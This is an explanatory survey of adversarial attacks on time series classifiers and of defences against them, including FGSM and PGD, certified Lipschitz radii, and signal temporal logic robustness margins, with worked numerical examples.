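# Adversarial robustness of time series classifiers: margins, training methods and certified bounds

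## How time series classifiers work and how they are attacked

A time series classifier is a program that takes a recording of measurements over time and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a recording of a heartbeat "irregular rhythm", a watch's recording of wrist motion "running", or a recording of a factory machine's vibration "worn bearing". Many of the most accurate classifiers are neural networks, which have a weakness that researchers first described for image recognition in 2014. Someone who knows the network can make it give a different label by altering the input too slightly for a person to notice. A classifier's adversarial robustness is its ability to keep the right label under such deliberate alterations.

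### From a recording to class scores

The input is an array X with n rows, one for each measured quantity, called a channel, and T columns, one for each time step. For example, a wrist sensor might record acceleration along three axes and rotation about three axes at 200 time steps. Then n = 6 and T = 200, so X holds 1,200 numbers. The classes might be walking, running, resting and climbing stairs. A series is univariate if it has one channel and multivariate if it has more, as in this example.

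Recordings are often longer than a classifier can take at once, so the program slides a fixed-length window along the recording and gives the classifier only the part inside it. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical example at CERN. As operators rotate a crystal that deflects stray particles out of the beam, two detectors record the beam losses, and a network classifies the latest window after each new reading.

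Before the network sees a window, the program usually normalises it. For each channel it subtracts the window's mean μ and divides by the window's standard deviation σ:

N(X) = (X − μ) / σ

This removes the sensor's offset and scale, so a change of 0.1 in a reading then equals a tenth of that channel's standard deviation.

The classifier then computes a score, or logit, for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. If walking scores 4.1 and climbing stairs comes second with 2.6, the logit margin is 1.5. An attack succeeds when it pushes this margin below zero.

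### Classifier families and their gradients

A classifier's loss is a number that is large when the classifier gives the correct class a low probability. Standard attacks need the gradient of this loss. For the wrist recording, the gradient is a list of 1,200 slopes, one for each reading, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that reading increases slightly.

Convolutional networks, such as ResNet, the fully convolutional network (FCN) and InceptionTime, slide short learned filters along the time axis and pool the outputs. Recurrent networks, such as the LSTM, process the steps in order and keep a memory of earlier ones. Transformers, such as PatchTST, cut the series into patches and use attention to relate them to each other. All three kinds of network are differentiable, so attacks can use their gradients.

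Distance-based classifiers compare a new series with stored examples. The best known gives the series the label of its nearest neighbour under dynamic time warping (DTW), which measures how much two series differ after stretching their time axes to align them as well as possible. This classifier outputs only a label, with no smooth score to differentiate.

Random-kernel methods fall in between. *ROCKET* (2019) introduced the idea of leaving the filters random and training only a linear classifier on their outputs. It uses 10,000 filters by default, according to *HYDRA* (2022). For each filter, Rocket keeps the maximum response and the proportion of positive responses (*HDC-MiniROCKET*, 2022). The maximum has a usable gradient, but the proportion changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The faster variant MiniRocket keeps only the proportion, so an ordinary gradient attack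 on it has no direction to follow. The failure of such an attack is little evidence of how far a series must change before its label changes.

### Budgets and access

An adversarial example is an altered series X′ that is close to X but receives a different label. Most papers measure closeness with one of two norms of the perturbation δ = X′ − X. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change in any single reading, and the l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The attacker must keep the chosen norm of δ at or below the perturbation budget ε.

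The two norms allow very different changes to the wrist recording. Under an l-infinity budget of 0.1, the attacker can change all 1,200 readings by up to 0.1 each, which gives an l2 norm of at most 0.1 × √1200, or about 3.5. The normalised window has an l2 norm of about 34.6, so the change can be a tenth of the signal's size. An l2 budget of 3.5 would also permit this, but it would let the attacker change a single reading by 3.5 standard deviations instead and leave the rest unchanged. Some later attacks replace both norms with measures based on time warping or statistical features.

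Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. *ReLATE+* (Kocal, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) defines a white-box attacker as one who has the model's architecture, parameters and gradients. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. The white-box setting is the natural one for testing robustness, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the model leaks or someone builds a good imitation of it. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues) calls the white-box assumption unrealistic, and it may well be for a hospital's private model.

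### One gradient step, then many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) came from image recognition, and Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, carried it over to time series. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss L at X, keeps only the sign of each slope, and moves every reading by the full budget in that direction:

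X′ = X + ε · sign(∇L(X, y))

where y is the label that the attacker wants to dislodge.

Suppose a series has four readings, x = (0.3, −0.1, 0.2, −0.1), and a two-class linear classifier has the logit margin m = 1.0·x₁ − 2.0·x₂ + 0.5·x₃ + 1.5·x₄. The margin is 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.15 = 0.45, which is positive, so the series is classified correctly. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), with respect to x is about (−0.39, 0.78, −0.19, −0.58), with signs (−, +, −, −). Shifting each reading by ε = 0.1 in the direction of its sign gives the attacked series (0.2, 0.0, 0.1, −0.2). Its margin is 0.20 − 0.00 + 0.05 − 0.30 = −0.05, so the predicted label changes.

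No reading moved by more than 0.1, but the margin fell by 0.5, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights (1.0 + 2.0 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 5). The sum has one term per reading, so if the weights for the wrist recording's 1,200 readings were of similar size, a far smaller ε would lower the margin by the same amount.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single large step with many small ones:

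1. Start from X plus a small random offset.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current series.
3. Move every reading by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
4. Return any reading that has strayed more than ε from its original value to the edge of the budget.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

Without the random offset, this procedure is the basic iterative method (BIM), also called iterative FGSM. For an l2 budget, step 3 uses the gradient scaled to length α, and step 4 shrinks the whole perturbation until its l2 norm is at most ε.

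On the four-reading series, with α = 0.04 and no random offset, the margin falls from 0.45 to 0.25, then 0.05, then −0.05. The last drop is smaller because clipping shortens the third step. A linear classifier has the same slopes everywhere, so both methods end at the same point. A network's slopes change as the series changes, so one long step follows slopes that hold only near the start. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues saw this effect on FordA, a set of engine-noise recordings, where FGSM became less effective as they raised ε, while BIM reduced accuracy almost to zero.

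### The first demonstrations

Most of this research uses data from two public archives. The University of California, Riverside (UCR) archive holds univariate data sets from many fields. The 2019 study used an edition with 85 data sets, and the 2018 edition has 128. The University of East Anglia (UEA) archive holds multivariate data sets.

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues knew of only one earlier attack on a time series classifier, which targeted a nearest-neighbour classifier with DTW on one simulated data set. They trained a ResNet on each of the 85 UCR data sets and attacked the test series at ε = 0.1, without using the true test labels. FGSM reduced accuracy by 43.2% on average and BIM by 56.89%. Accuracy fell on every data set except DiatomSizeReduction, where it was only 30% before the attack. On Coffee, a two-class set of spectra from Arabica and Robusta beans, FGSM reduced accuracy from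 100% to 50%, no better than guessing.

Short series were harder to attack. ItalyPowerDemand has only 24 readings per series, and both attacks needed a budget of about 0.3 to fool the network on it. The paper's explanation is that fewer readings give the attacker less to change, which agrees with the sum of weights above. The altered series also reduced the accuracy of an FCN that had not been used to create them, by 38.2% under FGSM and 42.8% under BIM, so an attacker can prepare an attack on one network and use it on another.

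A year later, Harford, Karim and Darabi (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multivariate Time Series*, attacked two classifiers, an FCN and nearest-neighbour DTW, on 18 multivariate data sets with 2 to 28 channels and 8 to 1,751 steps. One of the data sets, BasicMotions, has six channels and 100 steps, half the length of the wrist recording. Because nearest-neighbour DTW gave them no gradient, they trained a small convolutional network as a surrogate, or "student", to imitate the target's outputs (distillation). They then trained a second network to turn a series into an adversarial version that the student misclassifies, and tested the results on the real target. In the black-box tests, the student learned only from the labels the target predicted. Only the white-box attack on the FCN used the target's own gradients instead of a student.

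Each classifier was vulnerable on all 18 data sets to at least one of the two kinds of attack, but not always to both. The black-box attack on DTW found no adversarial examples on Cricket, and the white-box attack on DTW found none on AtrialFibrillation. On CharacterTrajectories, the direct attack on the FCN found 706 adversarial examples, while each attack on DTW found about 200. The black-box attack, which goes through a student model, found 9 for the FCN and 202 for DTW on that data set, and it found fewer for the FCN on 14 of the 18. Harford and colleagues concluded that DTW is the more robust of the two, but much of the FCN's apparent weakness came from the attacker's access to its gradients.

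The perturbations were also large. The study did not limit their size but reported the mean squared change. An l-infinity budget of 0.1 keeps the mean squared change at or below 0.01, and the direct attack on the FCN exceeded 0.01 on 17 of the 18 data sets. The comparison is rough because the recordings' scale varies between data sets, but these results do not show that tiny changes are enough to fool the classifier.

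### Attacks on newer architectures

Newer architectures are still vulnerable. Han (2025), in *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification*, ran six white-box attacks on InceptionTime, a convolutional network, across the 128 UCR data sets, with perturbations limited to ±0.1. Accuracy fell from 82.3% to between 43.7% (PGD) and 48.6% (FGSM).

Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, extended the comparison to a recurrent network and a transformer, using three two-class UCR data sets and a much larger budget of 0.3 to 0.4. Besides the two gradient attacks, they tested GENADA, a generator network that learns to produce perturbations and needs no gradients from the target once trained. The table gives the percentage of test series whose label changed, and the last column shows the best result among several generator designs.

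| Classifier | Data set | FGSM | Iterative FGSM, 10 steps | Iterative GENADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (recurrent) | PowerCons | 36.1 | 11.3 | 67.4 |
| LSTM (recurrent) | GunPoint | 53.3 | 82.0 | 77.3 |
| LSTM (recurrent) | Strawberry | 82.4 | 87.3 | 75.7 |
| PatchTST (transformer) | PowerCons | 38.2 | 67.4 | 57.2 |
| PatchTST (transformer) | GunPoint | 87.6 | 96.9 | 90.7 |
| PatchTST (transformer) | Strawberry | 62.9 | 89.3 | 90.0 |
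| ResCNN (convolutional) | PowerCons | 38.2 | 88.7 | 74.4 |
| ResCNN (convolutional) | GunPoint | 6.4 | 98.9 | 77.3 |
| ResCNN (convolutional) | Strawberry | 22.7 | 96.9 | 53.0 |

Every family of network can be fooled, but three small data sets are not enough to rank the families. The choice of attack also matters as much as the choice of network. Testing the convolutional network on GunPoint with FGSM alone would give a failure rate of 6%, but an iterative attack with ten smaller steps fools it 99% of the time. The iterative attack is usually stronger than FGSM, but it was the weakest of the three attacks against the LSTM on PowerCons.

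An attack can also overstate a classifier's weakness by using inputs that could never occur. At CERN, Fink and colleagues first let PGD alter the normalised window directly, with none of the constraints of the real system. Accuracy appeared to drop to 9.5%, but it was 76.7% when they checked each altered window against the deployed program and the noise limits they had set. Normalisation gives each channel a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so changing a single entry creates a window that no raw signal could have produced. They therefore moved the attack to the raw signal and passed the gradients back through the normalisation. On 296 test windows, accuracy then fell from 93.9% to 79.4%, and to 39.2% when they doubled the perturbation budget.

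### Surviving an attack and having a proof

All the accuracies under attack quoted so far measure empirical robustness. Each is the share of inputs for which a particular search found no adversarial example, so a better search might lower it. Fink and colleagues call their figure an optimistic estimate for this reason. PGD attacks with the same settings left 79.4% of their test windows correctly classified with one software library and 83.8% with another, a difference of 13 windows due to the software alone.

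A defence can unintentionally appear more robust than it is when it is tested against too few attacks. Han tested defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first. It raised InceptionTime's accuracy by 10 to 13 percentage points against three of the six attacks, but by only 2 points against PGD, and it slightly lowered accuracy against FGSM. Testing against only the first three attacks would have made the defence look successful.

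A certificate guarantees that the label stays the same for every X′ within distance r of X. For the four-reading classifier, an attacker with an l-infinity budget ε can lower the margin of 0.45 by at most 5ε, so the label cannot change for any ε below 0.09. This bound covers every altered series within the budget without testing any of them, so it also holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet. Deep networks allow no such shortcut. Fink and colleagues note that ruling out every adversarial example near an input is an NP-complete problem, which means that no known method solves all cases in reasonable time as networks grow. Practical certificates therefore give a radius r that is safe but may be well short of the distance to the nearest change of label.

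For a given classifier and budget, the true robust accuracy lies between two measurable numbers. The upper bound is the accuracy under attack, which falls as attacks improve. The lower bound is the certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have a proved radius at least as large as the budget. If the classifier still labels 80% of inputs correctly under attack and 30% are certified, then 50% withstand the attack but have no proof, and only a stronger attack or a tighter proof can determine whether they are robust.

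## What a robustness margin measures

Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy describe a whole test set at one chosen budget. Both depend on a distance that each recording has separately, its robustness margin. Take a recording X that the classifier correctly assigns to class c, and write F_j for the score of class j. The robustness margin is the size of the smallest perturbation that lets another class catch up with c:

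margin(X) = min ‖δ‖ over all δ for which F_j(X + δ) ≥ F_c(X + δ) for some j ≠ c

The minimum is over inputs that the classifier gets wrong, assuming that such small changes don't alter the true class. If the classifier already gets X wrong, the margin is zero.

*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) states the problem in this form and also requires X + δ to lie in a set of permitted inputs, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 1. For a heart-rate recording, the set might exclude negative readings. Excluding inputs never lowers the margin and may raise it, because the attacker has fewer candidates. The first attack at CERN did not apply such restrictions.

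### Scores, distances and proofs

The logit margin is a difference between scores, so it has no fixed relation to distance. In the earlier example, walking scored 4.1 and climbing stairs 2.6, a logit margin of 1.5. Multiplying the network's last layer by ten changes the scores to 41 and 26 and the logit margin to 15. Every input keeps its label, so the robustness margin stays the same.

A certified radius is a proved lower bound on the robustness margin. Certified accuracy at a budget of r is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. For example, if a test set has five windows, the classifier might label four of them correctly, with certified radii of 0.30, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.02, and get the fifth wrong with a certified radius of 0.25. Certified accuracy at 0.1 is then two in five, or 40%. The fifth window does not count, because its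 radius only proves that the wrong label is stable.

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the margin, because the smallest perturbation that changes the label cannot be larger than the one the attack found. Suppose the smallest successful attacks found on the four correct windows have sizes 0.52, 0.20, 0.31 and 0.06. At a budget of 0.1 only the last window fails, so accuracy under attack is 60%. The gap between 60% and 40% is due to the third window, whose margin lies somewhere between 0.05 and 0.31. A failed attack gives no bound. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that finding the smallest perturbation is usually a non-convex problem and therefore intractable, so practical attacks find only upper bounds.

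### From a logit margin to a certified radius

To turn a score difference into a distance, one needs to know how fast the scores can change. A function has Lipschitz constant L if changing its input by a distance d never changes its output by more than L·d. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, combine this constant with the logit margin m, measuring both inputs and score vectors in the l2 norm. The argument has four steps:

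1. Let a be the change in the score vector, F(X + δ) − F(X). By the definition of L, its l2 norm is at most L·‖δ‖₂.
2. The lead of class c over a rival j changes by a_c − a_j, so it shrinks by at most |a_c| + |a_j|.
3. If the squares of two numbers add up to at most s², their absolute values add up to at most √2·s, with equality when the two are the same size. The lead therefore shrinks by at most √2·L·‖δ‖₂.
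4. Every rival starts at least m behind, so none can catch up while √2·L·‖δ‖₂ is less than m.

The label therefore holds for every perturbation with

‖δ‖₂ < m / (√2·L)

With m = 2 and L = 10, the certified radius is 2/14.14, or 0.141. In the normalised wrist recording, changing a single reading by less than 0.141 standard deviations therefore cannot change the label. If the change is spread evenly over all 1,200 readings, the limit is 0.141/√1200, or about 0.004, per reading. The attacks in the previous section often used 0.1 per reading, about 25 times as much.

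The same conversion works for any series of nT readings. Changing each reading by e gives an l2 norm of e·√(nT), so an l2 radius r guarantees an l-infinity radius of r/√(nT). For a series of 24 readings, an l2 radius of 0.141 covers a change of 0.029 per reading. For a fixed l2 radius, quadrupling the number of readings halves the guaranteed change per reading. An l-infinity radius r also guarantees an l2 radius r, because no single change can exceed the l2 norm of the whole perturbation.

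Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the bound for every p-norm as m / (2^(1−1/p)·L), where L is now computed with inputs and scores measured in that norm. The factor in front of L is √2 for l2 and 2 for l-infinity. It is larger for l-infinity because the top score can fall and a rival's score can rise by the full allowed amount at the same time.

### How loose the bound is

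The exact Lipschitz constant of a large network takes too long to compute, so the usual method is to multiply the constants of its layers. The product is a valid upper bound, but it is usually loose, because the change that one layer magnifies most rarely becomes the change that the next layer magnifies most. For example, three layers with a constant of 3 each give a bound of 27, even if the whole network never magnifies a change by more than 5.

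Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how much each step loosens the certified bound for a small image classifier. With ordinary training, they estimated that the computed value of L was 39.9 times the true global constant. Using one global constant instead of a local one for each input loosened the bound by a further factor of 1.13. The smallest perturbation that an attack found was still 1.82 times the bound from the local constant. Overall, the median certified radius was 0.012, while the median successful attack had size 0.97. Most of that gap came from computing L rather than from the argument above. The factors are approximate because the researchers estimated the true constants from the largest gradients they could find. For a network trained to have a large margin relative to L, the factors were much smaller, at 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15.

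A global constant can also be a poor guide even when it is computed exactly. Hein and Andriushchenko note that an ideal robust classifier has nearly constant scores over large regions and changes sharply between them. These sharp changes determine the global constant, which applies even to inputs far from them. Their theorem therefore uses the steepest slope of F_c − F_j within a distance R of X. Because slopes may be steeper beyond that distance, the resulting radius is capped at R. One therefore tries several values of R and keeps the largest radius.

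For example, suppose c leads its only rival by 2, and the slope of the difference is at most 5 within distance 0.1, at most 6 within 0.3 and at most 10 within 0.5. The certified radii are then 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, so the best certificate is 0.3. The first radius is limited by R itself, because 2/5 = 0.4 is outside the region, and the third is limited by the steeper slope, because 2/10 = 0.2. In Hein and Andriushchenko's experiments, local constants were up to eight times smaller than global ones.

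The slope bound must hold everywhere in the region. CLEVER estimates a local slope bound from sampled gradients. This gives tighter figures but, as Luo and colleagues stress, no formal certificate. The sample may miss the steepest point, making the estimated bound too small and the radius too large.

Luo and colleagues list standard dot-product attention and LayerNorm as components with no finite global Lipschitz constant. LayerNorm uses the same formula as the normalisation of a time series window. Near a given window, this normalisation can magnify a raw change by up to 1/σ, where σ is the window's standard deviation and can be arbitrarily close to zero when a sensor barely moves. A radius of 0.141 after normalisation therefore corresponds to a much smaller change in a wrist sensor's raw readings when the wearer is resting than when they are running.

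### The same classifier under different norms

For a linear classifier, Hein and Andriushchenko show that the robustness margin is exactly the score difference divided by a norm of the weights. This norm is the dual of the one that limits the attacker, so an l-infinity budget uses the l1 norm (the sum of absolute values) and an l2 budget uses the l2 norm. The formula shows how much the margin depends on the norm. The four-reading classifier from the previous section has weights (1.0, −2.0, 0.5, 1.5) and a score difference of 0.45.

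| Attacker's budget | Divide 0.45 by | Robustness margin | Smallest change that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | l1 norm of the weights, 5 | 0.09 | Every reading by 0.09 |
| l2 | l2 norm of the weights, 2.74 | 0.164 | (−0.06, 0.12, −0.03, −0.09) |
| l1 | Largest absolute weight, 2 | 0.225 | The second reading alone, by 0.225 |

All three margins describe the same input and the same boundary between classes. The values 0.09 and 0.164 mean little without their norms, and comparing two papers that use different norms requires converting the margins first.

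The general conversion can be very pessimistic. Dividing the l2 margin by √(nT) gives the exact l-infinity margin for a linear classifier that weights all 1,200 readings equally, because its l2 margin is √1200, or 34.6, times its l-infinity margin. If the classifier uses only one reading, the two margins are equal, and the division underestimates the l-infinity margin by a factor of 34.6.

The linear case also shows that the √2 in the Lipschitz bound can make the certified radius smaller than the exact margin. A two-class classifier with score difference m can output the scores (m, 0) or (m/2, −m/2), which give the same labels and probabilities. For the four-reading classifier, the first version has L = 2.74 and a certified radius of 0.116. The second has L = 1.94 and a radius of 0.164, which equals the exact margin. Bounding the slope of each score difference directly removes this dependence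 on how the scores are written. Tsuzuku and colleagues do this in a second version of their bound, which multiplies the Lipschitz constant of the layers before the last by the l2 distance between the two classes' weight vectors.

### Budgets for a step, a channel or a whole recording

For a multivariate series, one must also decide which readings share a budget. A budget per time step limits the l2 norm of the change across all channels at that step. It suits an error that can recur at every measurement. A budget per channel limits each row of X separately, which is useful when the channels have different units or only one sensor is unreliable. A budget for the whole array limits the total change.

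The difference is large for the wrist recording, which has six channels and 200 steps. The middle column below gives the largest l2 norm the whole perturbation can have when each separate budget is 0.1. The last column gives the separate budget that the certificate of 0.141 covers.

| Budget applies to | Largest total l2 change | Covered by a total radius of 0.141 |
|---|---|---|
| Each reading | 0.1 × √1200 = 3.46 | 0.004 |
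| Each time step | 0.1 × √200 = 1.41 | 0.010 |
| Each channel | 0.1 × √6 = 0.24 | 0.058 |
| The whole array | 0.1 | 0.141 |

When a trajectory is longer than the classifier's window, the choice between a total budget and a budget per time step also determines how many labels an attacker can change. Suppose the windows do not overlap, the classifier does not normalise them, and each has a certified l2 radius of 0.141. To change one label, the attacker must use at least 0.141² = 0.02 of the squared budget in that window. A total l2 budget of 0.5 has a square of 0.25, so the attacker can change at most 12 labels, however long the trajectory. A budget per time step sets no such limit, because the attacker can use it in full in every window. If the windows overlap, the limit under a total budget is weaker, because one altered reading affects several windows.

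### A margin for written rules

Some classifications follow an explicit rule about the whole recording. For example, a monitor might raise an alarm unless a patient's heart rate stays at or below 120 beats per minute for a minute. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, is a formal language for such rules. The simplest rule is a predicate, which requires a function h of the readings at one moment to be at least zero. In the heart-rate example, h is 120 minus the heart rate. Longer rules combine predicates using "not", "and", "or" and operators that refer to an interval of time.

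STL robustness is a number that measures how strongly a recording satisfies or violates a rule. It follows the structure of the rule, starting from the predicates. Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Stars*, whose classifier STELLE compares series with a set of STL rules, give the standard definition, in which φ and ψ stand for any rules:

| Rule | Meaning at time t | Robustness at time t |
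|---|---|---|
| h ≥ 0 | The predicate holds now | h(x(t)) |
| not φ | φ fails | Minus the robustness of φ |
| φ and ψ | Both hold | The smaller of the two |
| φ or ψ | At least one holds | The larger of the two |
| always[a,b] φ | φ holds throughout t + a to t + b | The minimum over that interval |
| eventually[a,b] φ | φ holds at some moment from t + a to t + b | The maximum over that interval |
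| φ until[a,b] ψ | ψ holds at some moment s from t + a to t + b, and φ holds from t to s | The maximum over s of the smaller of ψ's robustness at s and φ's minimum from t to s |

One example requires a room to reach 25 degrees within ten minutes and then stay above 22 for an hour. In signal temporal logic (STL), this is eventually[0,10] (temperature ≥ 25 and always[0,60] temperature ≥ 22). Suppose the room is at 26 degrees after eight minutes and its lowest temperature in the following hour is 22.5. Measured from the eighth minute, the two parts have robustness 1 and 0.5, and "and" takes the smaller, 0.5. The whole rule has robustness 0.5 unless another starting time in the first ten minutes gives a higher value.

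A positive robustness value means that the recording satisfies the rule, and a negative value means that it violates the rule. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states this as a soundness theorem. A value of exactly zero can occur in either case. If a reading is exactly 5, "at least 5" and "not at least 5" both have robustness 0, but only the first is true. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the sign as a two-class classifier, with positive robustness for one class and everything else for the other.

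### Why small errors cannot change robustness much

STL robustness has a simple Lipschitz bound, which Das, Monir and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems*, prove by working up from the predicates. Let x and y be two recordings that differ by at most D at any moment. Suppose also that every predicate function is 1-Lipschitz, so that changing the readings by some amount changes h by no more than that amount. Then the robustness of any rule differs by at most D between x and y:

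1. For a predicate, the robustness is h at one moment, so it changes by at most D.
2. "Not" reverses the sign of both values and leaves the difference between them the same size.
3. For a minimum, suppose each value for x differs from the matching value for y by at most D. Pick the entry k where y's value is smallest. The minimum for x is no larger than x's value at k, which is at most y's minimum plus D. Exchanging x and y gives the same bound in the other direction.
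4. A maximum works the same way, so "and", "or", "always" and "eventually" all preserve the bound. "Until" is a combination of minima and maxima, and preserves it too.

If the predicates have other constants, the largest of them replaces 1. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Control for Interacting Agents under Logical Constraints* (2025) states this for any nesting of minima and maxima. Making a rule longer therefore doesn't worsen the bound if the predicates stay the same. In a neural network, by contrast, the bound is the product of the layers' constants, which is about 58 for ten layers with a constant of 1.5 each.

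The condition on the predicates needs checking for rules that compare channels. If a rule requires one sensor to read at least as high as another, h is the first reading minus the second. Changing both readings by 1 in opposite directions changes h by 2, so the constant is 2 when D is the largest change in a single reading. A robustness of 8 then covers only errors below 4 in each reading.

For the heart-rate rule, h = 120 − x(t) is 1-Lipschitz. If the highest reading during the minute is 112, the robustness is the smallest value of h, which is 8. Errors of less than 8 beats per minute, even in every reading, keep the robustness positive, so the verdict stays the same. The bound is exact here because raising the peak by slightly more than 8 breaks the rule.

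Akella, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Lipschitz Continuity of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Measures*, describe this guarantee as a tube around a recording. The tube's half-width is the robustness divided by the Lipschitz constant, and every trajectory inside it satisfies the same rule. The bound also extends to many recordings. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) shows that if no error exceeds η and the predicates are 1-Lipschitz, the probability of satisfying the rule changes by at most the probability that a recording's robustness lies within η of zero. For example, if 30 of 1,000 heart-rate recordings have a robustness between −2 and 2, errors of up to 2 beats can change the verdict on at most those 30.

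### What STL robustness leaves out

STL robustness can differ from the robustness margin. The STL literature calls the margin the robustness degree, which *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) defines as how far one can perturb the signal before the rule's truth value changes. *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) credits Fainekos and Pappas with proving that STL robustness, which is computed recursively, never exceeds the margin when the rule is satisfied. If the predicates are 1-Lipschitz, STL robustness is therefore a certified radius, and computing it takes one pass through the rule.

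The computed robustness can be far smaller than the error needed to make a rule false. For example, every possible reading satisfies the rule "the heart rate is at most 120 or at least 110". At 115 both parts have robustness 5, so the rule does too, although no error could make it false. The recursion handles each part separately and does not account for the fact that one must hold whenever the other fails.

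The guarantee also covers only errors in the recording, not disturbances to the system that produced it. Das and colleagues call the largest disturbance under which the system still satisfies the rule its resilience. Suppose a temperature x follows the equation dx/dt = −0.1x + d, where d is a disturbance. The effect of d accumulates, so a disturbance that never exceeds 1 can move the temperature by almost 10. A robustness of 8 in the undisturbed trajectory therefore guarantees a resilience of only 0.8.

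A robustness margin also doesn't guarantee protection against timing errors. Suppose a patient's heart rate is 80 beats per minute for the first 61 seconds and then jumps to 150. The rule "at most 120 from second 0 to second 60" has a robustness of 40. If the monitor's clock is off by two seconds, the jump appears at second 59 and the robustness falls to −30. The Lipschitz bound still holds, because the readings around the jump and the robustness both changed by 70. But the margin only covers reading errors below 40 beats per minute, and the two-second shift produced larger ones.

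For a signal that changes slowly, the pointwise bound does cover small shifts in time. If the heart rate never changes by more than 2 beats per minute each second, a shift of *s* seconds alters each reading by at most 2*s* beats per minute, so a robustness of 8 covers any shift shorter than four seconds. Without a limit on the rate of change, time shifts need a separate measure. *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) distinguishes the spatial robustness described here from time robustness, which measures how far a trajectory can shift in time before the verdict changes.

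### Three numbers called a threshold

The word "threshold" has three meanings in this field. Some authors use it for a certified radius, such as the 8 beats in the heart-rate example. This is a distance for a single recording, with a proof that smaller changes leave the label the same.

The 120 in the heart-rate rule is also a threshold, but it is part of the classifier. A person chooses it or a program learns it from data, and it applies to every recording. Changing it changes the certified radii. If a hospital raises the limit to 125, the recording with a peak of 112 has a radius of 13 instead of 8, although the patient's heart rate is the same. A rule can contain several such constants. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* gives the example of a share price that must reach a target K at least once and never fall below a floor L. With K = 110, L = 90 and a price that ranges from 94 to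 113, the robustness is 3, the smaller of 113 − 110 = 3 and 94 − 90 = 4.

A calibrated cutoff is a score threshold that a statistical procedure sets to keep errors rare. Wang and colleagues use one alongside the constants in their STL rules. The standard method, conformal prediction, scores each recording in a labelled calibration set, and a high score means that the label fits the rule badly. With 99 recordings and a permitted error rate of 10%, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. For a new recording, the method keeps every label that scores at or below the cutoff, and the true label is among them with at least 90% probability. This probability is an average over new recordings and calibration sets. The guarantee requires the new recording to be exchangeable with the calibration recordings, meaning that their order carries no information. An attacker who alters only the new recording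 breaks this condition, so the 90% guarantee no longer applies.

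## Which changes to a time series count as small

The robustness margin rests on the assumption that small changes to a recording do not change its true class. Whether this holds depends on the distance that defines "small". The l2 and l-infinity norms came to time series from image recognition. Both are l_p norms, which are calculated from the changes in individual readings, and several researchers have argued that this is the wrong way to compare recordings.

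### The argument about true labels

Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, make a case against l_p budgets that comes down to four steps:

1. An altered series exposes a mistake only if it still belongs to its original class. If the change turns a recording of walking into a plausible recording of running, "running" is the right answer.
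2. An l_p norm compares each reading only with the reading at the same time step.
3. A series that differs only in timing can therefore be far away, while a series that has lost the event that defines its class can be close.
4. A ball of fixed radius around a series may therefore contain members of other classes and leave out harmless shifts.

For example, suppose a series of 200 readings is zero except for a spike of height 5 at step 100. Moving the spike to step 101 changes two readings by 5 each, so the l2 distance is √50, or about 7.07. Moving it to step 150 gives the same distance. Erasing the spike changes only one reading, so the distance is 5. If the spike is the event that the classifier should detect, an attacker limited to an l2 distance of 6 can delete it but can't delay it by one step. The l-infinity distance is 5 in all three cases.

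Belkhouja and Doppa use real data to support the claim that a ball around one series can contain series from other classes. Chlorine Concentration has three classes and 166 readings per series, and some series from different classes lie within an l2 distance of 0.3. FGSM with ε = 0.3 changes a series by about 0.3 on average. If that average refers to single readings, the l2 size of the change is 0.3 × √166, or about 3.9, and the overlap is larger. Human Activities and Postural Transitions (HAPT) has six channels and 200 steps, like the wrist recording. Many of its series from different classes differ by less than 1.5 in every reading, while the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW), which searches for the smallest change that works, sometimes needed changes of 1.5 or more. *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa, 2022) adds WISDM, another activity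 data set. Some of its classes come within an l2 distance of 2 of each other, and PGD and FGSM needed a budget of at least 2 to succeed on more than 70% of the series.

Pairs like these limit every classifier, however it is trained. If a classifier labels both series of a pair correctly, the straight line between them must cross a class boundary. For a pair at distance 0.3, the two robustness margins therefore add up to at most 0.3, so at least one of them is 0.15 or less.

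The data support a weaker conclusion about actual attacks, because a ball that contains a member of another class also contains many other points, and an attack ends at only one of them. In 166 dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost at right angles, so a perturbation of size 0.3 in an unrelated direction moves a series to about 0.42 from a neighbour that was 0.3 away. Gradients tend to point towards other classes, so some attacks may change the true class, but neither paper counts how many do.

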